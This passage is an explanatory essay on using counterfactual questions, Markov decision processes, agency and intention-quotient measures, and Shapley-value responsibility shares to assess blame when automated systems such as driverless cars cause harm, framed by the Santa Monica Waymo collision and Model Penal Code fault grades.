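# Counterfactual Questions for Holding Sequential Decision Systems to Account

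## A harmful outcome and the two questions asked about it

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if some part of the past had been different. Lawyers and accident investigators ask such questions to work out who is to blame for a harm. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish how systems behave, now ask them about automated systems that act step by step, such as driverless cars. A driverless car makes a long series of small decisions, each of which changes the circumstances of the next, and it cannot testify about them afterwards.

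On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off. Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* reports that the child suffered minor injuries and that the car carried no safety operator. On 29 January, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, confirmed that it had opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution so close to a school.

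Nothing in the reports suggests that the Waymo car was meant to hit anyone, but a collision on its own is weak evidence either way. The same skid marks could come from a car programmed to run people down, a car whose makers never tested it around children, or a well-designed car in an unlucky accident. The blame differs between these cases, even though the harm to the pedestrian is the same.

### Grades of fault

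Criminal lawyers have a vocabulary for these differences. In the United States much of it comes from the Model Penal Code, a template statute from the American Law Institute. UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* reproduces the definitions, which come out as follows for a driver who hits a pedestrian:

- *Purpose*: hitting the pedestrian is the driver's conscious object. The Code treats "intentionally" as another word for this.
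- *Knowledge*: the driver is aware that a collision is practically certain, whether or not they want one.
- *Recklessness*: the driver consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of hitting someone, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would drive.
- *Negligence*: the driver ought to be aware of such a risk and isn't, and the failure departs grossly from reasonable care.
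- *Accident*: the driver hits the pedestrian with none of these faults. (The Code has no separate definition for this one; it is what remains.)

Knowledge is a separate grade because a driver can be sure of a result without aiming at it. Someone who speeds through a crowd to catch a ferry knows they will hit people, but would be glad if everyone got out of the way. To a bystander, this driver looks much like one who wants to hit people.

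*Crime and Culpability* (2009), a book on the theory of criminal law, gives the conventional ranking of culpable mental states, from worst to least bad, as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Under the provisions in H2O's *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, part of an open law casebook, a person who causes a death purposely or knowingly commits murder, a first-degree felony. Causing a death recklessly is ordinarily manslaughter, a second-degree felony, but it is murder if the recklessness shows extreme indifference to human life. Causing a death negligently is negligent homicide, a third-degree felony. H2O notes that the state does not prosecute some accidental killings and leaves the family to seek compensation through a civil suit. Legislatures have also enacted this scheme. For example, New Hampshire's criminal code has the same four culpable states of mind, as set out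 in New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*.

Another rule in the Code matters more for machines than its drafters could have expected. A conditional purpose still counts as a purpose, unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. So a driver who plans to hit a pedestrian only if one steps out has the purpose the offence requires, even though the driver hits nobody on most days.

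### Who answers for the car, and what its "intention" means

A court cannot usefully jail a car, so the party that answers for the harm it causes is normally its controller, meaning the person or organisation that built or deployed it. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) take as their natural starting point that a company that profits from deploying an automated system should bear the costs of the harm the system does, much as an employer often answers for its staff. They regard present systems as "fancy toasters" that stand in for a controller's decisions.

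To explain why a machine's intentions matter, Judson and colleagues quote the US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". Victims have more reason to resent deliberate harm, and the law usually punishes it more heavily than the same harm caused by accident. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) apply this distinction to manufacturers. They find it plausible that a manufacturer whose system harms intentionally should face a stricter standard than one whose system harms through negligence or accident.

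That is a premise about what the law should be. Lawmakers had not settled the liability of autonomous systems when these researchers wrote, and Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), still describes a comprehensive framework as something for the future. A finding about the car also does not translate directly into a finding about the company. A software fault could make a car behave as if it were hunting pedestrians, even though every document in the company's files shows that its engineers wanted the opposite. Judson and colleagues raise this kind of case but do not resolve it. They claim only that people must be able to recognise apparent intention in the program before they can argue about what it means for the controller.

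The word "intention" is hard to apply to a driving program, because the Code's definitions use the words "conscious" and "aware", and a program may be neither. Judson and colleagues address this by taking a functional view of intention. They point out that a court cannot replay a human defendant's thoughts either, so it establishes the facts and decides whether the person acted in a way consistent with a purpose to cause harm. An investigator can do the same with a program. On this view, calling a collision intended means that the program's behaviour fits the purpose of colliding, whether or not the program has an inner life. Cano Córdoba likewise sets aside the debate over machine consciousness and free will.

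The comparison with courts is reasonably good but imperfect. A court that infers purpose from conduct is inferring a state of mind, and a human defendant can give evidence about it. In the functional view, there is nothing to find beyond the fit between behaviour and purpose. Someone who thinks that blame requires a guilty mind will object that this changes the subject. The reply is that the controller is the one being judged, and knowing what sort of machine they released may be enough to grade their conduct. A second limit is that a program that picks its actions at random may for a while behave exactly as if it had a purpose, which is why Cano Córdoba writes of *evidence* of intentional behaviour rather than proof.

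In older symbolic AI programs with "belief-desire-intention" designs, engineers wrote the program's intentions into it explicitly, so an investigator could read them in the code. A system that learned to drive by trial and error contains no such explicit intentions, so the investigator has to rely on its behaviour, including how it would behave in circumstances that never arose.

### The car as a Markov decision process

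Asking exactly what the car might have done requires a precise model of its options. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use a Markov decision process (MDP) with three parts, $\mathcal{M} = (S, A, P)$.

$S$ is the set of states. A state describes everything about the world at one moment that matters to the case. In one state, for example, the car is 12 metres short of the crossing and moving at 4 metres per second, the pedestrian is on the kerb, and the road is wet. $A$ is the set of actions, here braking, accelerating and coasting. $P(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. On a dry road, braking might reduce the speed by 1 metre per second half the time and by 2 the other half. On a wet road, some of that probability shifts to the state in which the speed is unchanged.

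"Markov" refers to a restriction on $P$ under which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include any history that matters. Only the car chooses actions in this model. The pedestrian's steps are chance events whose probabilities are part of $P$. Cano Córdoba and colleagues defend this treatment by arguing that, for the study of a single agent, it makes no difference whether other people follow elaborate plans or act at random, as long as the probabilities are accurate.

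The agent is the automated system under examination, in this case the program that drives the car. The model represents it by its policy, a rule $\pi : S \to A$ that assigns an action to every state. (More general policies can randomise or use memory, but the simple kind is enough for now.) Because the policy covers every state, whether the road is wet or dry and whether the pedestrian crosses or waits, it also determines what the car would do in situations it never encountered.

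A trace is the sequence of states that a run passed through, $\tau = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$. In a crash, the states might be pedestrian on the kerb with the car 12 metres away, pedestrian in the road with the car 8 metres away, car still moving at 4 metres away, and impact. A trace is valid if at each step some action had a probability above zero of producing the next state. The harmful event is the set of states in which car and pedestrian collide, and the trace under investigation ends in one of them. Because $P$ involves chance, the same policy can produce many different traces from the same starting point. A careful policy will occasionally produce a trace with a collision, and one designed to hit pedestrians will produce many without, so a single trace, like a set of skid marks, is not enough to show which kind of policy was in use.

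### Counterfactuals

"If the car had braked a second earlier, it would have stopped in time" is a counterfactual, a conditional whose "if" part is false. Nobody can check it by observation, because the car did not brake earlier, so we need an account of what makes it true. Two accounts have shaped most of the work on accountability.

In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis analysed counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. There are many worlds in which the car brakes a second earlier, including some where the brakes also fail or the pedestrian has stayed at home. Lewis ignores the far-fetched ones and considers only the worlds most similar to the actual one. If the car stops in time in all of the most similar early-braking worlds, it *would* have stopped. If it stops in at least one of them, it *might* have. The answer therefore depends heavily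 on similarity, which is hard to measure for anything as complicated as traffic. Judson and colleagues adopt the distinction between "would" and "might" but decline to define a measure of similarity, and trust a human investigator to pick the scenarios that matter.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a situation as a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its causes. To intervene on a variable is to delete its equation, set its value by hand, and recompute whatever depends on it, leaving the other equations unchanged. Intervening is different from observing. Someone who sees the car brake can guess that its sensors have picked up a pedestrian. Forcing the brakes on shows what braking does to the car but gives no information about pedestrians.

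An investigator can often use either account, since both involve changing one thing and leaving as much else as possible the same. The investigator needs judgement to rank possible worlds under Lewis's account and to get the equations right under Pearl's. Neither account specifies which thing to change, and for an agent with a policy there are two natural candidates.

### The two questions

What the car does depends on the situation it is in and on the policy that it follows there. An investigator can hold either one still and vary the other:

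- **The alternatives question:** what could the agent have done differently? The investigator keeps the situation that occurred and varies the action, or the whole policy. Another program takes over the same car on the same wet road with the same pedestrian on the kerb.
- **The other-situations question:** how would the same agent have behaved had the situation been different? Here the policy stays and the situation changes. The same program drives, but now the road is dry, or there is no parked truck in the way.

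Both kinds of question are routine in human inquiries. Cano Córdoba and colleagues, from Graz University of Technology, Yale and New York University, posed them together for automated agents, and on the poster for their 2023 paper they assign a technique to each. They answer the alternatives question with probabilistic model checking, in which an algorithm uses the MDP to compute the exact probability of an event under a given policy, along with the highest and lowest probability that any permitted policy could achieve. They derive their two measures, agency and the intention quotient, from these probabilities. They answer the other-situations question by generating counterfactual scenarios, which are altered versions of what happened, and examining the agent in them.

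Researchers choose which technique to use for each question. Judson and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, answer the other-situations question by proof from the program's code. They need this question to distinguish three cars that have different goals but make the same move into a junction.

The two questions can also be hard to tell apart. Cano Córdoba and colleagues give "What if the car had driven slower?" as an example of a question an expert might ask, and they treat it as a change of scenario, like a change in the road surface. But the car's speed at any moment is largely the result of its own earlier actions. The question changes the situation if it covers only the final second before impact, but if it covers the whole approach to the crossing, it is about what the agent could have done differently. An investigator therefore has to decide when the situation begins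 before either question has a definite meaning.

The Santa Monica crash shows how much that can matter. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before contact, and that according to a peer-reviewed model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. This is the company's own answer to the alternatives question, with a human driver as the alternative policy, and it takes as given that the car was doing 17 when the child appeared. If the comparison began ten seconds earlier, the alternatives would include passing the double-parked cars more slowly. NHTSA said it would look at how Waymo's system is designed to behave in and around school zones, especially at pick-up and drop-off times. That includes mornings when no child ran out, and a car could react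 better than any human driver in the last second before this crash and still have a habit of passing schools too fast.

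## The first view: compare what the agent did with what it could have done

The argument for first asking what else the agent could have done is that its conduct is evidence of its intention only where it could affect the outcome. A car sliding on sheet ice towards a crossing is about as likely to hit the pedestrian whether its program brakes, accelerates or does nothing. A program that tries to hit pedestrians and one that tries to protect them would cause nearly the same crash, so the crash doesn't help us tell which program was driving.

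This view relies on a narrow sense of "intention", which Cano Córdoba uses for the state of the world that an agent plans towards. An agent with such a plan picks actions according to how they change its chances of reaching that state. Any choice is compatible with any plan if every available action gives the same chance. But when the chances differ greatly and the agent keeps picking actions that make a collision likely, innocent explanations become less plausible.

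Comparing the agent's conduct with its alternatives also takes into account how hard its situation was. Suppose a car had an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian under its own program. If no program could have lowered that risk from the same starting point, the car drove as well as possible. If another program could have lowered it to 8%, the 80% risk needs a lot of explaining.

Another advantage is that nobody has to think of the alternatives, because probabilistic model checking covers all the admissible policies. In an ordinary inquiry, an expert suggests a few things the driver might have done, and the conclusion depends heavily on which ones come to mind.

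### Three probabilities

Let $T$ be the set of collision states, and let $\Pi$ be the set of admissible policies, meaning those that the investigator accepts as fair comparisons. For any state $s$, the method needs three numbers:

- $P_\pi(s)$ is the probability that the car eventually reaches $T$ from $s$ if it follows its own policy $\pi$.
- $P_{\max}(s)$ is the highest such probability that any policy in $\Pi$ achieves.
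- $P_{\min}(s)$ is the lowest.

Nobody could find the last two by trying policies one at a time. A model with 100 states and 3 actions has $3^{100}$ policies, even before counting those that randomise or use memory. The algorithm works backwards from the collision instead. If every action is permitted in every state, the highest probability satisfies

$$
P_{\max}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in T \\ \max_{a \in A} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, P_{\max}(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
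$$

If the car has already collided, the probability is 1. From any other state, each action leads to next states with known probabilities. The algorithm multiplies each probability by the value of the next state, adds up the products for each action, and keeps the largest total. For $P_{\min}$ it keeps the smallest total. For $P_\pi$ it uses the total for the action $\pi(s)$.

Because the value of one state depends on the values of others, the algorithm can start by giving every state outside $T$ the value 0, then repeatedly apply the equation to all the states. After $k$ rounds, the values are the exact probabilities of a collision within $k$ steps, and they increase towards the final answer. Starting from 0 matters because the equation can have more than one solution. For a parked car that stays parked, it only requires the state's value to equal itself. Any number satisfies that, but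 starting from 0 gives the correct one.

The method does not sample runs, so its answers are exact for the model, though only as accurate as the model itself. When every policy is admissible, it also loses nothing by ignoring policies that use memory or randomness because, as Cano Córdoba notes, policies without either already achieve the highest and lowest probabilities.

### Agency and the intention quotient

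Agency at a state is the gap between the two extremes:

$$\sigma(s) = P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s).$$

An agency of 1 means the choice of policy determines whether the collision happens, while a value close to 0 means the choice hardly matters. The formula doesn't include the agent's own policy, so agency measures how much any driver's choice of policy could have affected the outcome in that situation.

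The intention quotient places the agent's policy within that gap:

$$\rho_\pi(s) = \frac{P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)}.$$

The quotient is 0 if the agent makes the collision as unlikely as any admissible policy could, and 1 if it makes the collision as likely as any could. Cano Córdoba interprets the quotient as the amount of evidence for intentional behaviour, and agency as the confidence an investigator can place in that evidence.

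Cano Córdoba starts from a simpler, yes-or-no definition, under which the agent intends the collision if its policy makes the collision as likely as possible. Cano Córdoba then relaxes this definition because an agent can pursue something and still fall short of the optimum. Its engineers may have stopped training early, it may be trading the collision off against other goals, such as arriving on time, or it may have learned in a simulator that doesn't quite match the road.

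He also proves that agency is the same whether an investigator asks about reaching the collision or avoiding it, while the quotient changes from $\rho_\pi(s)$ to $1 - \rho_\pi(s)$. For example, a quotient of 0.9 towards hitting the pedestrian becomes 0.1 towards missing them.

A crash is a whole trace $\tau$, so the investigator has to combine the states. The agency of a trace, $\sigma(\tau)$, is the plain average of the agency of its states. The quotient of a trace is an average too, but each state counts in proportion to its agency:

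$$\rho_\pi(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma(s_i)\,\rho_\pi(s_i)}{\sum_i \sigma(s_i)} = \frac{\sum_i \big(P_\pi(s_i) - P_{\min}(s_i)\big)}{\sum_i \big(P_{\max}(s_i) - P_{\min}(s_i)\big)}.$$

Substituting the definitions gives the right-hand form, which is easier to interpret. The numerator adds up the excess risk of the agent's policy, meaning its risk above the unavoidable minimum, and the denominator adds up the most excess risk that any admissible policy could have carried. A state with no agency has a quotient of 0/0, but in this form it adds nothing to either sum.

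If the trace has enough agency, Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat a high quotient as evidence of intentional behaviour and a low quotient as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. In all other cases, they judge the evidence insufficient. In their pedestrian-crossing study, the thresholds are 0.5 for agency, 0.75 for a high quotient and 0.25 for a low one. Cano Córdoba calls these values reasonable but arbitrary, and suggests that a criminal court would want stricter ones than a civil court.

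### A car that brakes too late

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian on a road that is dry at first and then icy. On the dry road, braking stops the car with probability 0.9 and coasting never does. If the car doesn't stop, it reaches the ice, where it hits the pedestrian with probability 0.8 if it brakes and 0.9 if it coasts. The car under investigation coasts on the dry road, brakes on the ice, and hits the pedestrian.

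The calculation works backwards from the collision, where all three probabilities are 1. On the ice, the highest is 0.9 (coast), the lowest is 0.8 (brake), and the car's own is 0.8 because it brakes there. On the dry road, a car that brakes reaches the ice one time in ten, so the lowest probability is $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. A car that coasts always reaches the ice, so the highest is $1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$. The policy under investigation coasts and then brakes, which gives $1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$.

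| State | $P_{\min}$ | $P_\pi$ | $P_{\max}$ | Agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Ice | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Collision | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |

The car has the same 0.8 chance of a collision on the dry road and on the ice, but it could have avoided nearly all of that risk on the dry road and none of it on the ice. Over the whole trace, agency is $(0.82 + 0.10 + 0)/3 = 0.31$ and the quotient is $0.72/0.92 = 0.78$.

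On the ice the car did the best thing possible, so its score there is 0. This lowers the quotient only from 0.88 to 0.78, because the ice accounts for about a ninth of the total agency. (An unweighted average would have been 0.44.) Cano Córdoba discusses a similar agent, which stays close to the maximum until the final state and then changes course, and judges the change "too little and too late to exonerate" the agent.

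A car that does the reverse brakes on the dry road, slides onto the ice through bad luck, then coasts and hits the pedestrian. Its quotient for the same trace is $(0.01 + 0.10)/0.92 = 0.12$. Each car braked once, but their scores are far apart because the brakes were useful in only one of the two places, and the scores seem to rank the cars correctly.

The weighting ignores the order of events. A program trying to hit the pedestrian would have had no reason to brake on the ice, so coasting and then braking looks more like slow reactions than malice. A quotient of 0.78 doesn't reflect this, but Cano Córdoba's separate notion of commitment does. An agent is committed to an event if, from some point in the trace onwards, its quotient stays high in every state where the event is still feasible and not yet practically certain. The car that braked on the ice fails this test if that point must come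 before the impact. However, Cano Córdoba's wording allows the point to be the impact itself. No state would then have to meet the condition, and any car that had crashed would pass, so an investigator would have to tighten the definition.

Agency depends heavily on where the investigator starts and ends the trace. Leaving out the collision state raises it from 0.31 to 0.46, while keeping that state and adding three time steps of a stationary wreck lowers it to 0.15. The car does the same thing in all three versions, and the quotient stays at 0.78. The quotient can also change with the choice of trace. It is 0 if the trace starts on the ice, with agency at most 0.10, and 0.88 if the trace covers only the dry road, with agency at 0.82.

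With the thresholds from the crossing study, only the dry-road version produces a verdict, which is intentional behaviour. A manufacturer's lawyer would therefore want the analysis to start on the ice, while the victim's lawyer would want it to end before the car reaches the ice. The Santa Monica crash raised the same difficulty, since Waymo's comparison began when the child appeared. An investigator can reduce the problem by reporting agency for each state, as in the table, because those figures don't depend on where the analysis starts or ends.

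### What "could" means for a program

The policy in this example is deterministic, so the car always coasts in the dry-road state. One objection is that it is then unclear what it means to claim that the car could have braked, since the 0.08 in the table was calculated for a different program. On this objection, agency is a fact about other programs, and it is unfair to hold that fact against the program that was driving.

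The reply is that "could" refers partly to the actions available, not to the program departing from its own rule. The brakes worked and the road was dry, so a signal to brake would have stopped the car nine times in ten, whichever program was in control. If someone had cut the brake line, braking would not have been available, and an accurate model would predict no effect from the signal.

"Could" also refers to the policies that the controller might have deployed. Before the car went on sale, its engineers chose one program over others, including some that brake for people on dry roads. The controller's options matter most because the controller answers for the harm.

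Suppose the engineers make the program non-deterministic, so that it brakes on the dry road one time in a thousand, at random. That same program could then have braked, in the objector's sense. But nobody would think the controller more answerable for the other 999 approaches than before. So whether a controller is answerable doesn't seem to depend on whether its program can vary its own behaviour.

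This reply is convincing about the controller, but it doesn't help someone who wants to blame the program itself. Because it treats agency as a matter of what the controller might have deployed, it also requires excluding from the comparison any policies that no controller could have deployed or that no one would want deployed.

### Which alternatives count

A car that never moves can't run anyone over, so including such cars in the comparison lowers $P_{\min}$ to nearly zero in most situations and makes ordinary driving look suspicious. Suppose fog is so thick that the most careful moving car still hits a pedestrian with probability 0.3, while the worst car does so with probability 0.9. Compared only with other moving cars, the most careful one has a quotient of 0. If the comparison also includes a car that parks until the fog lifts, the most careful moving car's quotient rises to $0.3/0.9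 = 0.33$, which is too high to clear it under the crossing study's threshold, even though its driving hasn't changed.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore exclude what they call "unreasonably slow-moving cars". In the crossing study, they exclude policies that stop the car when there is no pedestrian within 15 metres. This is sensible on a clear day, but someone might argue that a responsible car should park in fog. Choosing $\Pi$ settles this dispute about reasonable care before the algorithm runs.

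The upper end is just as sensitive. Suppose that a careless car in the same fog hits a pedestrian with probability 0.4. Compared with all moving cars, including one that aims at people, agency is 0.6 and the careless car's quotient is $0.1/0.6 = 0.17$, which counts as evidence that it was not acting intentionally. Suppose instead that the investigator includes only policies that a reputable manufacturer might sell, and the careless car is the worst of these. Agency falls to 0.1 and the car's quotient rises to 1. The investigator can no longer conclude that the car was not acting intentionally, and agency is too low to conclude that it was. If the investigator left the careless car's own policy out of $\Pi$, its quotient could exceed 1, which is why Cano Córdoba requires the set to include the agent's policy.

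A subtler problem is that a policy in an MDP can respond to any part of the state, including the position of a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. Unless $\Pi$ rules it out, $P_{\min}$ may come from a policy that brakes for people the car's sensors cannot detect, which no real controller could carry out. To exclude such policies, the investigator has to require that a policy take the same action in any two states that the sensors cannot tell apart.

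That requirement makes the computation much harder. If the investigator only forbids certain actions in certain states, the algorithm skips those actions when it looks for the largest or smallest total. But when two states must share an action, the best choice in one depends on the other, so the state-by-state recursion no longer gives the right answer.

So the quotient is exact, but it depends on a judgement about which alternatives were reasonable. Cano Córdoba recommends that all the parties agree on the thresholds beforehand, and they have at least as much reason to agree on $\Pi$.

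### Several agents

Treating everyone else as part of chance is defensible when judging a single car, but when two automated cars collide, the analysis of each would treat the other as chance. Both cars might turn out to have high agency, and neither analysis would divide the harm between them. Cano Córdoba leaves aside this "problem of many hands", along with cases in which a group ought to answer for an outcome that none of its members intended.

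In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) model the situation as a game in which all the agents act at the same time. They divide responsibility among the agents using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a joint result according to what each participant adds to it.

In their example, two automated cars approach a junction in snow, one heading west and the other north. Neither brakes, so they crash. Braking would have failed to stop the westbound car with probability 0.2 and the northbound car, which has less grip, with probability 0.6.

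Mu and Najib assign a value $v(J)$ to every coalition (subset of agents) $J$. This value is the crash probability if the members of $J$ act as they actually did and all other agents do whatever best prevents the crash. If the coalition is empty, both cars brake and they crash only if both fail to stop, so $v = 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. If only the westbound car acts as it actually did, the northbound car brakes and fails to stop with probability 0.6, so $v = 0.6$. If only the northbound car acts as it did, the westbound car brakes and fails to stop with probability 0.2, so $v = 0.2$. If both act as they did, $v = 1$.

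To find the shares, imagine that both cars start out braking and then revert, one after the other, to what they actually did. If the westbound car reverts first, it raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.6, which adds 0.48. If it reverts second, it raises the risk from 0.2 to 1, which adds 0.8. Its share is the average, 0.64. The northbound car adds either 0.08 or 0.4, so its share is 0.24. For $n$ agents in a set $N$, the share of agent $i$ averages over all the possible orders:

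$$D_i = \sum_{J \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|J|!\,(n-|J|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(J \cup \{i\}) - v(J)\big).$$

The two shares add up to 0.88, which is the crash probability of 1 minus the 0.12 that nobody could have avoided. Mu and Najib prove that the agents' shares always add up to the avoidable part of the risk. They also prove that agents who contribute equally get equal shares, and that an agent who makes no difference gets none. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, both shares would be 0.

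With a single agent, the formula reduces to $P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)$, the numerator of the intention quotient. For the car that braked too late, this difference is 0.72 on the dry road. The method has no counterpart to $P_{\max}$, so it measures how much avoidable risk an agent added but not how close the agent came to the worst it could have done. The westbound car's share of 0.64 is not evidence that it was trying to crash. Mu and Najib say that they are not formalising moral responsibility.

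The westbound car carries more of the blame because it was better able to stop. If the northbound car had perfect brakes and still didn't use them, its share would rise from 0.24 to 0.6 for the same conduct, and the westbound car's share would be 0.4. The lower share for the northbound car is reasonable if its poor grip was bad luck. But if its controller sent it out in the snow on worn tyres, the formula reduces the controller's blame because of those tyres, and the investigator needs to start the analysis earlier, when the controller chose them.

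Mu and Najib are also wrong to claim that an agent's share cannot fall when the event is described more broadly, as long as the broader event is avoidable (which in their definition means that some choice of strategies gives it a probability below 1). For example, suppose a lone car in a skid will hit something with probability 0.5 whatever it does, but can steer towards either a pedestrian or a hedge. If it steers at the pedestrian, its share and its agency are both 0.5 for "hits a pedestrian" and 0 for "hits something". An investigator who defines the event too broadly can therefore miss the only choice the car had.

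*Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an earlier measure, the degree of responsibility, which uses the observed run and doesn't require knowing any agent's policy. The method takes one moment of the run at a time and keeps the situation as it was. In each hypothetical case, a coalition of agents switches to the safest available actions while the others repeat what they actually did. From the next moment on, all agents act as safely as possible. The algorithm computes the lowest probability of a safety violation in each case, and the Shapley value then divides responsibility among the agents.

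In Niu and colleagues' method, the coalition consists of the agents that change their conduct, whereas in Mu and Najib's it consists of the agents that don't. This makes no difference for a single decision. In the snow example, a Shapley division of the fall in risk again gives 0.64 and 0.24. Over several steps, however, Mu and Najib's formula gives one figure for the whole policy, while Niu and colleagues' method gives one for each mistake. Suppose the lone car had coasted on both the dry road and the ice. Mu and Najib's formula gives $0.9 - 0.08 = 0.82$. Under Niu and colleagues' method, coasting on the dry road adds 0.72 to the risk even if the car then does its best, and coasting on the ice adds another 0.10. The separate figures are more useful to an engineer who wants to know what to fix.

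Both methods need much more computation as the number of agents grows, because two cars form four coalitions and twenty cars form more than a million. Niu and colleagues reduce the computation partly by first identifying the agents that might be responsible. They tested their measure on simulated versions of three crashes from NHTSA's records.

However, assuming that everyone acts safely afterwards can understate an agent's responsibility. Suppose a car pulls out in front of an automated truck, the truck doesn't brake, and they crash. The car could have prevented the crash by waiting, or the truck by braking, and Mu and Najib's formula gives each a share of 0.5. In Niu and colleagues' analysis, pulling out adds no risk because the truck brakes in the imagined continuation, so all the avoidable risk is attributed to the truck's later failure to brake. This is fair to the car if trucks normally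 brake reliably, but much too generous if the car's controller knew that this model of truck does not.

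## Changing one action in the run that actually happened

The probabilities behind agency and the intention quotient are forecasts of what a policy is likely to lead to from a given state, made before the outcome is known. But after a crash, the pedestrian's family usually wants to know whether that particular collision would still have happened if the car had braked.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the difference with a braking car. A driver who asks whether braking hard will avoid an accident wants a forecast. Someone who asks afterwards whether hard braking prevented the accident wants a judgement about a single run, which has to account for what happened in it, including luck. For example, the road may have had less grip than usual that morning, so gentler braking would have failed.

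A forecast is the better guide to intention, because a program has to choose its action before the chance events that affect the outcome. If a car coasts towards a pedestrian when braking was forecast to be far safer, that choice is evidence about its goal, even if the brakes would not have helped. The judgement about a single run matters more for causation. A program could be trying to hit someone and still make no difference to whether they get hit. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give the example of medical malpractice, where a patient has to show that proper care would have prevented the injury.

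### Replaying a run with the same luck

Judea Pearl's procedure for judging a single run requires a structural causal model, in which an equation computes each variable from its causes and a chance term. For an MDP, the main equations are

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t), \qquad A_t = \pi(S_t).$$

The chance term $U_t$ stands for everything that affects the step but isn't part of the state, such as a patch of oil or a gust of wind. Once $U_t$ has a value, the next state follows with certainty. Pearl's three steps are abduction, action and prediction:

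1. Infer the chance terms from the run that occurred, by ruling out any values that would have produced a different run.
2. Change the action, and leave the rest of the model alone.
3. Replay the run with the new action and the chance terms from step 1.

In the run that happened, the car coasted on the dry road, braked on the ice and hit the pedestrian. The forecast for a car that brakes in both places was $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$.

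To replay the run, the investigator first infers what they can about the chance terms from what happened. Coasting on the dry road always takes the car to the ice, so its arrival there gives no information about whether braking would have stopped it. On the ice, the car braked and still hit the pedestrian, so the chance term there must be one that makes braking fail. The investigator then changes coasting to braking on the dry road. Braking there fails to stop the car one time in ten. In those cases, the car reaches the ice and brakes, but the same chance term makes it hit the pedestrian again. The risk of a collision is therefore $0.1 \times 1 = 0.10$.

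The replay gives a higher risk than the forecast because the investigator now knows that the car was unlucky on the ice. If the car had been lucky and missed, the replayed risk would have been 0. The car's own policy produces the unlucky run 80% of the time and the lucky one 20% of the time, so the average over both is $0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.08$, which equals the forecast. Oberst and Sontag prove that, in general, if an investigator takes all the runs that one policy produces and replays them under a second policy, the results average out to the forecast for the second policy.

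### Why the MDP may not settle the answer

In that example, the probabilities in the MDP were enough to determine the answer, but often they aren't. Suppose instead that the car coasted on the ice and hit the pedestrian, and the family asks whether braking on the ice would have avoided the collision.

In 100 icy approaches, each with its own fixed luck, suppose coasting hits the pedestrian in 90 and braking in 80, as the MDP predicts. The MDP doesn't determine how these cases overlap. If braking misses in all 10 approaches where coasting misses, it saves the pedestrian in only 10 of the 90 where coasting hits, and the answer is $10/90 = 0.11$. But braking can also lock the wheels, so it might hit the pedestrian in all 10 approaches where coasting misses. Then its 20 misses all fall among the other 90, and the answer is $20/90 = 0.22$. Any value in between is also possible.

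The range can be much wider. Suppose a car can swerve left or right, and each carries a risk of 0.5. Here are two stories that fit:

- The steering has a hidden fault and fails half the time, whichever way the car tries to go. If the car swerved left and hit the pedestrian, swerving right would not have helped.
- The steering works, but the pedestrian jumps left or right at random. If the car swerved left and hit the pedestrian, swerving right would certainly have missed.

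An MDP that records only each action's risk is the same in both stories, but the probability that the other action would have avoided the collision is 0 in one story and 1 in the other. Mixtures of the two stories give every probability in between.

More test drives wouldn't help, because nobody can send a car both left and right through the same moment with the same luck. A million runs would only give a better estimate of the two 0.5s. Oberst and Sontag accept that data on how often each action leads to each outcome cannot test the assumptions needed to pick one answer. But an investigator may well have other evidence. A camera recording that shows which way the pedestrian jumped would determine the answer, and the investigator could then add the jump to the model as a separate variable.

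### The Gumbel-max assumption

Without such evidence, an investigator who wants a single number has to assume something about the overlap. Oberst and Sontag propose a principle called counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome $i$ occurred. Let $P$ be the probabilities under the action taken and $P'$ those under the alternative. The replay may switch from $i$ to another outcome $j$ only if the alternative raises the probability of $j$ relative to that of $i$:

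$$\frac{P'(j)}{P(j)} > \frac{P'(i)}{P(i)}.$$

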